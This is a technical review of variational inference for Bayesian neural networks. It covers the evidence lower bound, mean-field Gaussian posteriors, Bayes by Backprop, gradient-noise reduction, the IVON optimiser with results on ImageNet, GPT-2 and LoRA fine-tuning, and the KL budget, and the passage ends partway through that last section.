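# Variational inference for Bayesian neural networks: predictive uncertainty and the KL budget

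## Bayesian neural networks and the variational objective

A Bayesian neural network is a neural network whose weights have a probability distribution instead of single values. In an ordinary network, an input passes through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. The number of sums in a layer is its width. Training changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error on a set of labelled examples, and it ends with one value for each weight. Usually many other settings of the weights would have fitted the examples about as well, and those settings can give very different predictions for an input unlike any of the examples. Because an ordinary network keeps only one setting, its output doesn't reflect this disagreement, and it may assign 95% confidence to a wrong answer. With a distribution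 over weights, we can compare the predictions of many plausible networks, and the spread of their predictions for an input is a measure of uncertainty.

The posterior distribution over the weights can't be computed exactly for a network of practical size. Variational inference replaces it with a simpler distribution, usually an independent Gaussian for each weight, and uses gradient descent to bring that as close to the posterior as its shape allows. *Variational Inference*, a review for statisticians by Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2018), traces the idea to a 1987 procedure for a neural network. A standard modern version, from *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015), needs only about twice as many parameters as an ordinary network. The objective has one term for explaining the data and another for staying close to the prior, and much of the odd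 behaviour of variational networks comes from the balance between them.

### Prior, posterior and prediction

Write w for all the weights together and D for the training set, a list of inputs x with labels y. The prior p(w) is a distribution over weights that the modeller picks before seeing the data, most often an independent Gaussian with mean zero for each weight. The likelihood p(D | w) is the probability that the network with weights w assigns to the labels in D. A classifier outputs class probabilities, so its likelihood is simply the product of the probabilities of the correct classes. In regression the usual choice is to treat the output as the mean of a Gaussian from which the label comes. Bayes' rule combines prior and likelihood into the exact posterior:

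p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D), where p(D) = ∫ p(D | w) p(w) dw

The denominator p(D) is the evidence, the probability of the labels averaged over all the networks that the prior allows.

A model with a single weight w provides a simple example. Its output is w·x, the prior on w is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0, 1), and the label noise has variance 1. Given one observation, y = 2 at x = 1, the exact posterior is N(1, ½). Its mean lies halfway between the prior mean and the observation, and it is narrower than the prior.

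To predict, one averages over the posterior. The posterior predictive for a new input x is

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

which Blundell and colleagues compare to an ensemble of infinitely many networks, each weighted by how probable its weights are. In practice one draws some number of weight settings, runs the network with each, and averages the output probabilities. The same average over the prior is the prior predictive: what the model predicts before it has any data.

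In the one-weight model the evidence integral has a closed form because everything is Gaussian. In a real network the weights affect the output through layers of nonlinear functions, and the integral has no closed form. Integrating numerically on a grid is also infeasible, since ten points per weight would require 10¹⁰⁰ evaluations for a toy network of a hundred weights. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, describe the posterior as extremely high-dimensional and often multimodal, meaning that it has several separate peaks. Some of the peaks are copies of each other, because exchanging two hidden units, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the function unchanged. With a layer of ten units, every good setting of the weights has about 3.6 million equivalents.

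Researchers nevertheless have two routes to exact Bayesian answers, which they use as benchmarks. The first, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), draws samples by treating the current weights as the position of a particle on a landscape whose height is the negative log of the posterior density. It gives the particle a random push, follows the motion for a while, and then accepts or rejects its final position. HMC uses only gradients and differences of the log posterior, so the unknown evidence cancels. Over a long enough run, the accepted positions follow the exact posterior. Radford Neal applied the method to neural networks in 1995, and the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) treats recent runs that use the whole training set at every step as the reference posterior. Such runs take far too much computation for routine use.

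The second route is to take the network's width to infinity. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. If a network has one hidden layer and the prior variance of its output weights is inversely proportional to the width, its output is a sum of many small independent contributions. By the central limit theorem, the prior over functions then approaches a Gaussian process as the width grows. This is the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP), and a similar limit holds for deeper networks. The exact posterior also converges, and when the label noise is Gaussian, the limiting mean and variance have explicit formulas. Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, work with the simplest case, a linear network, for which the NNGP posterior is that of Bayesian linear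 regression.

### The evidence lower bound

Variational inference needs a measure of how far the simple distribution q(w), the variational posterior, lies from the exact one. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[ln q(w) − ln p(w)]

where E_q is the average over draws from q. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. It is also lopsided: KL(q ‖ p) and KL(p ‖ q) are in general different numbers.

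Minimising KL(q ‖ p(w | D)) looks circular, since the formula contains the very posterior that nobody can compute. Bayes' rule gets round this. Replacing ln p(w | D) by ln p(D | w) + ln p(w) − ln p(D) gives

KL(q ‖ p(w | D)) = E_q[ln q(w)] − E_q[ln p(w)] − E_q[ln p(D | w)] + ln p(D)

The first two terms on the right are KL(q ‖ p(w)), the divergence of q from the prior. Moving things across,

ln p(D) = { E_q[ln p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ p(w)) } + KL(q ‖ p(w | D))

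The part in braces is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. The left side does not depend on q, so any change in q that raises the ELBO lowers the divergence from the exact posterior by the same amount, and one can maximise the ELBO without knowing the evidence. Because a KL divergence is never negative, the ELBO never exceeds the log evidence, hence the name. If the family from which q is chosen contains the exact posterior, the maximum equals the log evidence. Otherwise a gap remains, and the ELBO alone is not enough to determine its size.

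In the one-weight model, setting q equal to the prior gives an expected log-likelihood of −3.42 nats and a KL term of zero, so the ELBO is −3.42. Setting q equal to the exact posterior N(1, ½) raises the expected log-likelihood to −1.67 and the KL term to 0.60. The ELBO is then −2.27, which equals the log evidence.

Two KL divergences appear in the identity and are easy to confuse. The divergence from the exact posterior measures the quality of the approximation and is not computed. The divergence from the prior is part of the objective and is what people mean by "the KL term". Blundell and colleagues call it the complexity cost, to distinguish it from the likelihood cost. In the example, moving q away from the prior raised the expected log-likelihood by 1.75 nats and the KL term by 0.60 nats. A move that raises the KL term by more than the expected log-likelihood lowers the ELBO, so the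 data limit how large the KL term of the best q can be. This limit is the KL budget.

### Independent Gaussian weights

The most common family is the mean-field Gaussian, in which every weight j is an independent Gaussian with its own mean μ_j and variance σ_j². For a prior of N(0, 1) on each weight the KL term has a closed form:

KL(q ‖ p) = ½ Σ_j (μ_j² + σ_j² − 1 − ln σ_j²)

With a standard normal prior, a weight whose approximate posterior has mean 0 and variance 1 adds nothing to the KL term. Moving the mean to 1 adds half a nat. Keeping the mean at 0 and shrinking the standard deviation to 0.1 adds 1.81 nats, and each further halving of the standard deviation adds about 0.69 (ln 2). The KL term sums over all weights, so a million weights with a standard deviation of 0.1 contribute 1.8 million nats even if all their means are 0.

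For a prior variance s² other than 1, μ² becomes μ²/s² and σ² becomes σ²/s² in the KL term. Zhang and Randrianarisoa use prior variances that shrink with the number of inputs and with the width. They note that one can equally well keep N(0, 1) weights and put the scaling factors into the network itself, which leaves the KL term unchanged.

### Why the fitted weights are too narrow

The approximation q has to differ from the exact posterior p somewhere, and the direction of the divergence determines what kind of error it makes. KL(q ‖ p) is the average of log(q/p) over draws from q. If q puts weight on a region where p is nearly zero, the ratio q/p becomes huge there and the divergence becomes large. If q misses a region where p has plenty of mass, few draws from q land there, so the omission increases the divergence only mildly. The minimizing q therefore tends to fit inside the region where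 p has mass.

If two weights have a Gaussian posterior with variance 1 each and a correlation of 0.9, its contours are long thin ellipses along the diagonal. A mean-field q treats the weights as independent, so its contours can't tilt to match, and a circle wide enough to match each weight's variance would extend far outside the ellipse on both sides. The best q has the right mean and a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 for each weight, which is the variance of one weight when the other is held fixed. According to *Weighted Fisher divergence for high-dimensional Gaussian variational inference* (2025), the mean-field optimum for a Gaussian posterior matches the precision of each weight, which is the reciprocal of this conditional variance, and underestimates the overall variance. Such correlations are common in networks. If a unit multiplies its input by a and the next layer multiplies the result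 by b, the data constrain mainly the product, so a larger a goes with a smaller b.

Minimising the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(p ‖ q), would give the correct variance for each weight, as *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) notes for factorised Gaussians. But KL(p ‖ q) is an average over the exact posterior, and we would not need q if we could compute that average.

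The problem is worse when the posterior has several peaks. A single Gaussian covering two peaks would also put probability on the unlikely region between them, so q usually fits only one peak and leaves out the disagreement between different good solutions. Gillis and Trappenberg give this as a reason variational networks underestimate uncertainty.

A mean-field network's predictions can be too uncertain as well as too confident. In the two-weight example, the sum of the weights has a variance of 3.8 under the exact posterior but only 0.38 under q. Their difference has a variance of 0.2 under the exact posterior and 0.38 under q, nearly twice as much. Even though q makes the distribution of each weight too narrow, it can make predictions too uncertain where the output depends on a combination of weights that the exact posterior constrains tightly through correlation.

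### Two kinds of uncertainty, and how to score them

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data. Valdenegro-Toro's lecture notes, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), give the example of measuring a table with a ruler. The readings differ slightly each time, and taking more of them does not make any single reading less noisy. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right weights, and more data reduces it. A classifier trained on a hundred dogs and one cat will do badly on cats until it trains on more of them.

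In regression with a fixed noise level the two simply add. The predictive variance is the noise variance plus the variance of the network's output across draws of the weights. For classification the usual tool is entropy, H(p) = −Σ p ln p, which is largest when all classes are equally probable:

H(average prediction) = average of H(each prediction) + epistemic part

The epistemic part is the mutual information between the label and the weights. Suppose two draws of the weights each assign a probability of 0.5 to both of two classes. The average prediction has an entropy of 0.69 nats, all of it aleatoric. If instead one draw gives the first class a probability of 0.99 and the other gives it 0.01, the average prediction and its entropy stay the same, but each draw's prediction has an entropy of only 0.06 nats, so nearly all the uncertainty is epistemic. Gillis and Trappenberg caution that the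 split is a modelling convention, because the same variability may count as aleatoric under one choice of model and input features and as epistemic under another.

Researchers cannot observe the true uncertainty, so they score predictions against outcomes. The negative log-likelihood is the average of −ln p(correct label) over test examples. A probability of 0.9 on the correct label contributes 0.11 nats, and a probability of 0.01 contributes 4.6, so confident errors dominate the score.

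A model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. To compute the expected calibration error, one sorts the test predictions into bins by confidence, the probability of the top class, and takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. If average confidence in a bin is 90% and accuracy is 75%, the gap is 0.15. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions per bin, and it depends somewhat on the choice of bins. A model can also have a low error without being useful. On a test set with ten equally common classes, a model that always assigns 10% to each class has an error of zero but can't distinguish between them. The negative log-likelihood avoids this problem because it rewards both calibration and informative predictions.

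Out-of-distribution detection tests how a model's uncertainty responds to inputs that do not resemble its training data. A common test trains the model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and then mixes photographs of house numbers into the test inputs. The score is usually the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen foreign input receives a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Gillis and Trappenberg recommend reporting several scores, since good calibration on familiar inputs is a weak predictor of behaviour on shifted ones.

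### Tempering and cold posteriors

Many practitioners do not use Bayes' rule as it stands, because a modified posterior often predicts better. They introduce a temperature T, with T = 1 for the ordinary posterior, in one of two ways. Likelihood tempering raises only the likelihood to the power 1/T, while a cold posterior raises the whole product, prior included, with T below 1:

tempered: p(D | w)^(1/T) · p(w)

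cold: ( p(D | w) · p(w) )^(1/T)

Tempering at T = ½ is the same as counting every observation twice. Putting the tempered posterior into the derivation of the ELBO, and multiplying through by T, gives the objective

E_q[ln p(D | w)] − T · KL(q ‖ p(w))

so tempering the likelihood and multiplying the KL term by T are one operation. For a cold posterior the same steps lead elsewhere. The KL term consists of the negative entropy of q and the negative expected log prior, and T then multiplies only the entropy.

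In the one-weight model at T = ½, tempering changes the posterior from N(1, ½) to N(4/3, 1/3), moving the mean toward the observation and reducing the variance. Cooling changes the original posterior to N(1, ¼), which halves the variance and leaves the mean unchanged. In any linear model with Gaussian noise, the cold posterior has the same mean as the exact posterior at every T.

Papers use the terms "cold" and "tempered" inconsistently. Aitchison (2020), in *A Statistical Theory of Cold Posteriors in Deep Neural Networks*, writes λ for the temperature in tempering and keeps T for cold posteriors, whereas Zhang and Randrianarisoa call likelihood tempering "cold" whenever T is below 1, although the prior is unchanged. With Gaussian priors, a cold posterior is a tempered posterior with a tighter prior, as Aitchison points out, because raising N(0, 1) to the power 1/T gives N(0, T) up to a constant.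 Sampling studies mostly cool the whole posterior, while variational studies mostly temper the likelihood. At T = 0.1 with a nominal N(0, 1) prior, studies that cool the whole posterior effectively use a prior variance of 0.1, so their results are not directly comparable with those from likelihood tempering at the same T.

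## Training a weight distribution by stochastic gradients

Training maximises the ELBO by adjusting two numbers for each weight, its mean μ and its standard deviation σ. The KL term is easy to compute when the prior and q are both Gaussian, because it then has a closed form. The expected log-likelihood is hard to compute because it averages over q a function that involves every nonlinear layer of the network.

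### From exact averages to sampled ones

Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, found a case where the average has an exact answer: a network with one hidden layer, linear outputs and a squared-error loss. If the weights are independent Gaussians, the total input to a hidden unit is Gaussian too, and a table prepared in advance converts its mean and variance into the mean and variance of the unit's output. The output layer only adds up such contributions, so the mean and variance of the network's prediction follow, and

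expected squared error = (target − mean prediction)² + variance of the prediction

The second term therefore penalizes noise in the weights, while the KL term favors it, since a precise weight lies further from the prior than a vague one. Hinton and van Camp interpret the KL term as the description length of the weights for a receiver who knows only the prior. Their exact calculation doesn't extend to networks with several hidden layers.

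*Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* (Graves, 2011) replaces exact calculation with sampling. The method draws weights from q and uses backpropagation to compute the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight. Averaging these derivatives over draws estimates the derivative of the expected loss with respect to μ. The derivative with respect to σ² is half the average second derivative of the loss. Second derivatives take a lot of computation, so Graves used the squared first derivative instead, which is exact only if the network models the data perfectly. In the one-weight model from the previous section (y = 2 at x = 1, with prior variance and noise variance both 1), the second derivative of the loss is 1 everywhere. The squared gradient averages 1.5 under the exact posterior, and training with it gives a variance of 0.41 instead of the correct 0.5.

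Even so, the method reduced error when Graves trained a speech-recognition network with about 140,000 weights. The phoneme error rate was 23.8%, compared with 27.1% for ordinary maximum-likelihood training and 25.4% for training with a fixed amount of weight noise. The method took 384 passes through the training data, while maximum likelihood took 44.

### Bayes by Backprop

Blundell and colleagues obtained unbiased gradients for both μ and σ without any second derivatives. Because q depends on μ and σ, one can't simply draw a weight and differentiate. They instead write a weight as w = μ + σε, where ε is a draw from N(0, 1), a technique known as reparameterisation. The randomness now comes from a distribution with no adjustable parameters, and the derivative of w is 1 with respect to μ and ε with respect to σ. To keep σ positive, they train an unrestricted number ρ and set σ = ln(1 + e^ρ),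 a function called softplus.

Training processes the data in minibatches, small random subsets of perhaps a hundred examples, and B of them make up one pass through the data, or epoch. With a prior of N(0, 1) on every weight, each minibatch involves these steps:

1. Draw ε_j from N(0, 1) for every weight j.
2. Compute σ_j = ln(1 + e^ρ_j) and w_j = μ_j + σ_j ε_j.
3. Run the network with weights w, add up −ln p(y | x, w) over the minibatch, and backpropagate to get g_j, the derivative of that sum with respect to w_j.
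4. Add the derivatives of KL/B, the minibatch's share of the KL term: Δμ_j = g_j + μ_j/B, and Δρ_j = [g_j ε_j + (σ_j − 1/σ_j)/B] / (1 + e^(−ρ_j)).
5. Subtract a small multiple of Δμ_j from μ_j and of Δρ_j from ρ_j.

A single backpropagation pass provides g_j for both updates. That is why the algorithm fits so easily into existing software.

Suppose q starts at the prior in the one-weight model, so μ = 0 and σ = 1. A draw of ε = 0.5 gives w = 0.5 and g = w − 2 = −1.5. The KL derivatives are zero at the prior, so the step correctly raises μ. But gε is −0.75, so the step also raises σ, although the exact posterior has a σ of only 0.71. If the draw were ε = −0.5 instead, gε would be 1.25 and σ would fall. The gradient for σ is unbiased but very noisy, since gε averages 1 over all draws, which correctly lowers σ, but has a standard deviation of 2.4.

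Blundell and colleagues estimate the KL term from the same draw of the weights, as ln q(w) − ln p(w), which allows priors for which the KL has no closed form. Where a closed form was available, they found that the two ways of computing the KL performed equally well, but the choice of prior mattered a lot. On handwritten digits, a network with two hidden layers of 1,200 units had an error rate of 2.04% with a Gaussian prior, compared with 1.88% for ordinary training. With a mixture of a wide and a narrow Gaussian as the prior, the error rate was 1.32%, about the same as the 1.36% for dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

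Bayes by Backprop has performed less well on larger problems since 2015. In *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024) trained a 20-layer image network on CIFAR-10. Bayes by Backprop reached 91.1% accuracy with an expected calibration error of 0.053, while plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) reached 91.9% and 0.040.

### The KL term's share of each minibatch

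The ELBO contains the log-likelihood of every training example but only one KL term. If each of B minibatches adds the whole KL term to its own loss, an epoch counts the KL term B times, which is the same as training at temperature T = B. Graves gave the correct weight on the KL term in each minibatch loss as 1/B.

In practice the mistake is easy to make, because deep-learning libraries usually average the loss over a minibatch instead of adding it up. Take 50,000 training examples in minibatches of 128, so that B is about 391. The right multiplier for the KL term is then 1/391 with a summed loss and 1/50,000 with an averaged one. Other combinations change the temperature:

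| Loss over the minibatch | Multiplier on the KL term | Effective T |
|---|---|---|
| summed | 1/391 | 1 |
| averaged | 1/50,000 | 1 |
| summed | 1 | 391 |
| averaged | 1/391 | 128 |
| summed | 1/50,000 | 1/128 |

At temperature T the one-weight model has the tempered posterior N(2/(1+T), T/(1+T)). At T = 391 its mean is 0.005 and its variance 0.997, so the model has learned almost nothing from the observation. At T = 1/128 the mean is 1.98 and the standard deviation 0.09, which is nearly a point estimate. Neither error causes a crash, but the first looks like a network that fails to learn and the second like a well-trained network with suspiciously little uncertainty. The multiplier is therefore worth checking before drawing conclusions about variational inference from either result.

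The minibatches' shares of the KL term need not be equal, as long as they add up to one over the epoch. Blundell and colleagues got good results by giving about half of the KL term to the first minibatch, a quarter to the second, and so on. After ten minibatches only about a thousandth of the KL term remains, so the objective for the rest of the epoch consists almost entirely of the likelihood term. They considered this scheme most useful at the start of training, when the data have changed the weights only slightly.

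### Gradient noise

Bayes by Backprop usually draws the weights once per minibatch, because a separate draw for every example would be slow. All the examples then see the same noise, and their errors don't cancel. Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015), in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, worked out the consequence. For a minibatch of M out of N examples, the variance of the estimated log-likelihood is

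N² [ Var(L_i)/M + ((M − 1)/M) · Cov(L_i, L_j) ]

where L_i is the log-likelihood of example i. The first part shrinks as the minibatch grows, while the second approaches a constant. If the covariance is 1% of the variance, going from 100 examples to 1,000 cuts the total by less than half, and going further gains almost nothing.

The weights of a fully connected layer affect the loss only through the layer's weighted sums, so the local reparameterization trick samples these sums directly, separately for each example, instead of sampling the weights. For inputs a_i and independent Gaussian weights with means μ_i and variances σ_i², each sum is Gaussian with mean Σ a_i μ_i and variance Σ a_i² σ_i². A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs then needs a thousand random numbers per example instead of a million. The gradient for σ is also less noisy, because each sum depends on one random number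 instead of a thousand.

Kingma and colleagues measured the variance of the top-layer gradients in a digit classifier after ten epochs, with minibatches of 1,000. The variance was 49,000 with shared weight noise, 14,000 with separate weights for each example, 7,800 with local reparameterisation, and 2,800 in the same network without noise. An epoch took 1,635 seconds with separate weights for each example and 7.4 seconds with local reparameterisation.

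The local reparameterization trick is exact only for layers that use each weight once per example. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position, and a recurrent network applies the same weights at every time step, so the sums at different positions or steps are correlated. *Flipout* (Wen, Vicol and colleagues, 2018) also handles these cases. It uses one noise matrix for the whole minibatch but changes the signs of its entries from example to example. Each example gets a random sign for every input and every output of the layer, and the noise on the weight from input i to output k is multiplied by both signs. Because Gaussian noise is symmetric around zero and independent between weights, the flipped matrix has the same distribution as the original and the gradient remains unbiased.

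Wen and colleagues split the variance of a gradient over M examples into three parts:

shared noise: α/M + ((M − 1)/M)(β + γ)

Flipout: α/M + ((M − 1)/M) γ

Here α is the variance for a single example, β is the covariance that the random signs remove, and γ is the covariance that remains. In every network tested, γ was so small that the variance kept falling as 1/M across all minibatch sizes tested, as if every example had its own weights. Flipout needs two matrix multiplications where shared noise needs one, so a step takes about twice as much computation. Sharma and Jennings (2020) found in *Bayesian Neural Networks at Scale* that image networks with Flipout layers took about 2.4 times as long to train as ordinary ones for the same number of epochs.

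### The starting σ, KL annealing and prediction

Starting q at the prior, where the KL term is zero, rarely works in a large network. If a unit has 1,000 inputs of size 1 and every weight has σ = 1, the noise in its weighted sum has a standard deviation of about 32, and any signal from the means is lost. With σ = 0.01, the standard deviation is about 0.3. Graves started σ at 0.075. Kingma and colleagues, who made σ proportional to the size of each weight, capped it at the absolute value of the mean because they found that very large values made the gradients too noisy for the optimiser to escape poor solutions.

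KL annealing starts the temperature at 0, so that the network first fits the data, and raises it to 1 over some number of epochs. The final objective is the ordinary ELBO, but the schedule can affect where training finishes because neural networks have many local optima, including ones in which much of q has fallen back to the prior. The method comes from work on variational autoencoders, which are generative models with the same kind of objective. There is less evidence that it helps with weight distributions. Sharma and Jennings describe the method, but they kept the temperature at 1 and saw no improvement when they changed it. If the temperature stops rising before it reaches 1, the result is a tempered posterior. Kingma and colleagues explicitly tempered the posterior by dividing the KL term by 3 throughout training, which seemed to prevent underfitting.

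Each prediction averages the outputs of several networks drawn from the trained q, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of draws, while the sampling error shrinks only with the square root of that number. If the probability of a class has a standard deviation of 0.2 across draws, an average of ten draws has a standard error of about 0.06. Graves instead ran the network once with the mean weights, which takes less computation but ignores the spread between networks, and reported that this worked well for speech recognition.

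### IVON: variances from curvature

Bayes by Backprop treats σ as one more parameter for gradient descent, with the noisy gradient described above. An alternative starts from the condition that σ must satisfy at the optimum. Setting the derivative of the ELBO with respect to σ_j² to zero gives

1/σ_j² = 1/(prior variance) + N × (average curvature of the loss in w_j)

where the curvature is the second derivative of the loss per example, averaged over draws from q. If the loss rises steeply on either side of a weight's mean, the weight gets a small variance. In the one-weight model the curvature is 1, so 1/σ² = 1 + 1 and σ² = ½, as it should be. An optimiser that tracks the curvature therefore gets the variances for free.

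Improved Variational Online Newton (IVON), by Shen and colleagues, does this at about the cost of Adam, the usual optimiser for large networks. It belongs to the natural-gradient methods, which measure the size of a step by how much it changes the distribution q. A shift of 0.01 in a mean is tiny if σ is 1 and huge if σ is 0.001, and an ordinary gradient step ignores the difference. At each step IVON does the following:

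1. Draw w_j = μ_j + σ_j ε_j and compute g_j, the gradient of the average minibatch loss at w.
2. Estimate the curvature as ĥ_j = g_j (w_j − μ_j)/σ_j².
3. Move a running average h_j a small part of the way toward ĥ_j, with a correction that keeps h_j positive.
4. Move μ_j against (ḡ_j + δμ_j)/(h_j + δ), where ḡ_j is a running average of the gradients and δ is the weight decay, a pull toward zero.
5. Set σ_j² = 1/(λ(h_j + δ)).

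The estimate in step 2 works because the noise in w changes where the gradient is evaluated. Near the mean, the gradient is roughly s + cσε, where s is the slope and c is the curvature. Multiplying it by ε/σ gives sε/σ + cε², whose average is c. The first term averages zero but is large when σ is small, so IVON has to average over many steps. A typical setting moves h 1/100,000 of the way toward the new estimate at each step.

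The effective sample size λ sets the weight of the KL term. IVON minimises λ times the average loss plus the KL term, so λ = N gives the ordinary ELBO, and in general the temperature is T = N/λ. (Aitchison's λ in the previous section was itself a temperature.) Too small a λ makes the weights so noisy that training becomes unstable, and too large a λ shrinks q nearly to a point. Shen and colleagues mostly kept λ = N but used larger values for fine-tuning on very small datasets.

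Changing λ also changes the prior, because the formula in step 5 implies a prior variance of 1/(λδ). Doubling λ with δ fixed therefore halves the prior variance and gives a cold posterior at T = ½. Tempering only the likelihood requires halving δ as well.

The starting curvature h₀ matters a good deal too, because it fixes the starting σ. Shen and colleagues varied it for the 20-layer CIFAR-10 network. Converted to σ with their settings of λ = 50,000 and δ = 0.0002, the results were:

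| h₀ | Starting σ | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.13 | 9.9% | 2.303 | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 0.044 | 86.7% | 0.448 | 0.102 |
| 0.5 | 0.006 | 92.7% | 0.217 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 92.3% | 0.261 | 0.033 |

With a starting σ of 0.13, the network learned nothing. It gives each of the ten classes a probability of 10%, so its negative log-likelihood is ln 10 and its calibration error is the lowest in the table. Each step replaces one part in 100,000 of h, so h₀ still has a weight of about 14% in h after the 200,000 steps of these runs. The final variances therefore depend partly on the user's choice of h₀. *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (2026) recommends combining a small h₀ with a large λ to keep training stable, which is another way to start with a narrow q.

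### Results on ImageNet and GPT-2

Shen and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image network with 26 million weights, on the 1.3 million photographs of ImageNet, which fall into 1,000 classes:

| Method | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.2% | 1.018 | 0.066 |
| SGD | 76.6% | 0.917 | 0.038 |
| IVON, mean weights only | 77.3% | 0.884 | 0.035 |
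| IVON, average of 64 draws | 77.5% | 0.869 | 0.022 |

AdamW, the common variant of Adam, is a weak baseline for this kind of network, and IVON's accuracy gain over SGD is about 0.8 points. IVON achieves nearly all of this gain when it predicts with the means alone. The noise during training seems to lead to better weights, and Shen and colleagues suspect that it favours flat regions, where small changes to the weights do little harm. Averaging over draws adds little accuracy but accounts for most of the improvement in calibration over SGD. The contrast is sharper on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, where an 18-layer network trained with IVON had a calibration error of 0.152 at the means, worse than SGD's 0.113, and 0.021 after averaging.

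They also trained language models with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch on 49 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text. Perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token, fell from 18.1 with AdamW to 17.9 with IVON for the model with 125 million weights, from 14.5 to 14.1 at 355 million, and from 13.0 to 12.6 at 773 million. The last difference is a modest gain of about 0.03 nats per token, and tuning may account for part of it, because the IVON settings came from a grid search on a smaller model and the AdamW settings from earlier work. Still, earlier variational methods had not succeeded in training language models of this size.

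IVON and AdamW both took 0.38 hours to train the small CIFAR-10 network. On GPT-2, IVON took 18.5 hours against AdamW's 15.0 for the smallest model and 44.7 against 37.5 for the middle one, and it used 6% and 17% more memory respectively. IVON also works badly with batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales activations using minibatch statistics, so the ResNet-50 in the comparison used a different kind of normalisation.

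Gradient noise still limits IVON at this scale. *SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction* (2025) adds a correction based on occasional gradients over much larger batches, again for the 125-million-weight GPT-2. Perplexity dropped each time the correction was turned on. But the extra gradients took as much computation as tripling the minibatch size, which gave similar results.

### Fine-tuning and other uses since 2025

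Most later work with IVON fine-tunes existing models. In *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025) combined IVON with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a pretrained model and trains only a small correction to some of its weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, and the distribution q covers only the entries of these thin matrices. After training, they set the 10% of entries with the largest variance to zero, which improved calibration further.

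They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with 3 billion weights, on six sets of multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. One of the rivals, BLoB, applies Bayes by Backprop to one of the two thin matrices, with a form of Flipout. Another, Laplace-LoRA, trains with AdamW and afterwards fits a Gaussian to the curvature around the solution. The averages over the six sets were:

| Method | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Negative log-likelihood |
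|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 79.5% | 0.187 | 1.74 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 79.2% | 0.082 | 0.55 |
| BLoB, means only | 80.1% | 0.109 | 0.65 |
| BLoB, 10 draws | 78.4% | 0.054 | 0.52 |
| IVON, means only | 80.8% | 0.133 | 0.80 |
| IVON, 10 draws | 80.7% | 0.101 | 0.65 |

IVON has the best accuracy, and all the Bayesian methods are far better calibrated than AdamW. BLoB with ten draws has about half IVON's calibration error and a better likelihood, but its accuracy is more than two points lower. So the older algorithm remains competitive when the main aim is good probabilities, at least for a few million trainable weights on top of a frozen model.

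On grade-school mathematics problems, with a majority vote over 32 answers, the 3-billion-weight model Qwen-2.5-3B solved 66.9% when trained with AdamW. Trained with IVON, it solved 68.3% using the mean weights and 68.7% when the answers came from different draws of the weights. Cong and colleagues note that lowering λ after training makes the draws more varied. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) uses the same setting in reinforcement learning for language models, where varied draws help a model explore different answers.

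IVON has also done well on spiking networks, whose units communicate through discrete pulses. Abdennadher and Garner (2026), in *Practical Bayesian Inference for Speech SNNs*, trained such networks to recognise spoken commands. With λ = N and 20 draws, IVON raised accuracy from 77.0% to 79.9% and cut the calibration error from 0.022 to 0.013. The comparison also changed the minibatch size and the dropout rate, so some of the gain may not be due to IVON.

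The clearest failure is on a small problem in *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026), which proposes a competing method of approximate inference. Even with the best settings from an exhaustive search, IVON diverged on 14 of 20 random seeds, while DMA produced a usable posterior on every seed without tuning. IVON's scores on the other six seeds varied widely. On one of them it extrapolated better than DMA, with a negative log-likelihood of −0.40 against 0.54.

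## How much divergence from the prior the data can pay for

A finite set of labels can raise the expected log-likelihood by only a finite amount, and the size of the KL budget follows from this limit.

### Deriving the budget

Let q* be the distribution that maximises the ELBO within the chosen family, here the mean-field Gaussians. If the prior is also an independent Gaussian for each weight, it belongs to the same family. Its KL term is zero, so its ELBO is just the expected log-likelihood under the prior. Since q* is the best member of the family, it does at least as well:

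E_q*[ln p(D | w)] − KL(q* ‖ p) ≥ E_p[ln p(D | w)]

Moving terms across gives the budget:

KL(q* ‖ p) ≤ E_q*[ln p(D | w)] − E_p[ln p(D | w)]

Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) use this inequality as one step of a longer proof in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*. The right-hand side still contains q*, but we can replace its first term with the highest log-likelihood any network could reach. For a classifier, this maximum is zero, reached when every correct label gets probability 1, so the KL term of q* can't exceed the prior's total loss on the training set.

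For regression with noise variance σ_y², Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues (2022), in *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference*, give the corresponding formula:

KL(q* ‖ p) ≤ Σ_n [s²(x_n) + y_n²] / (2σ_y²)

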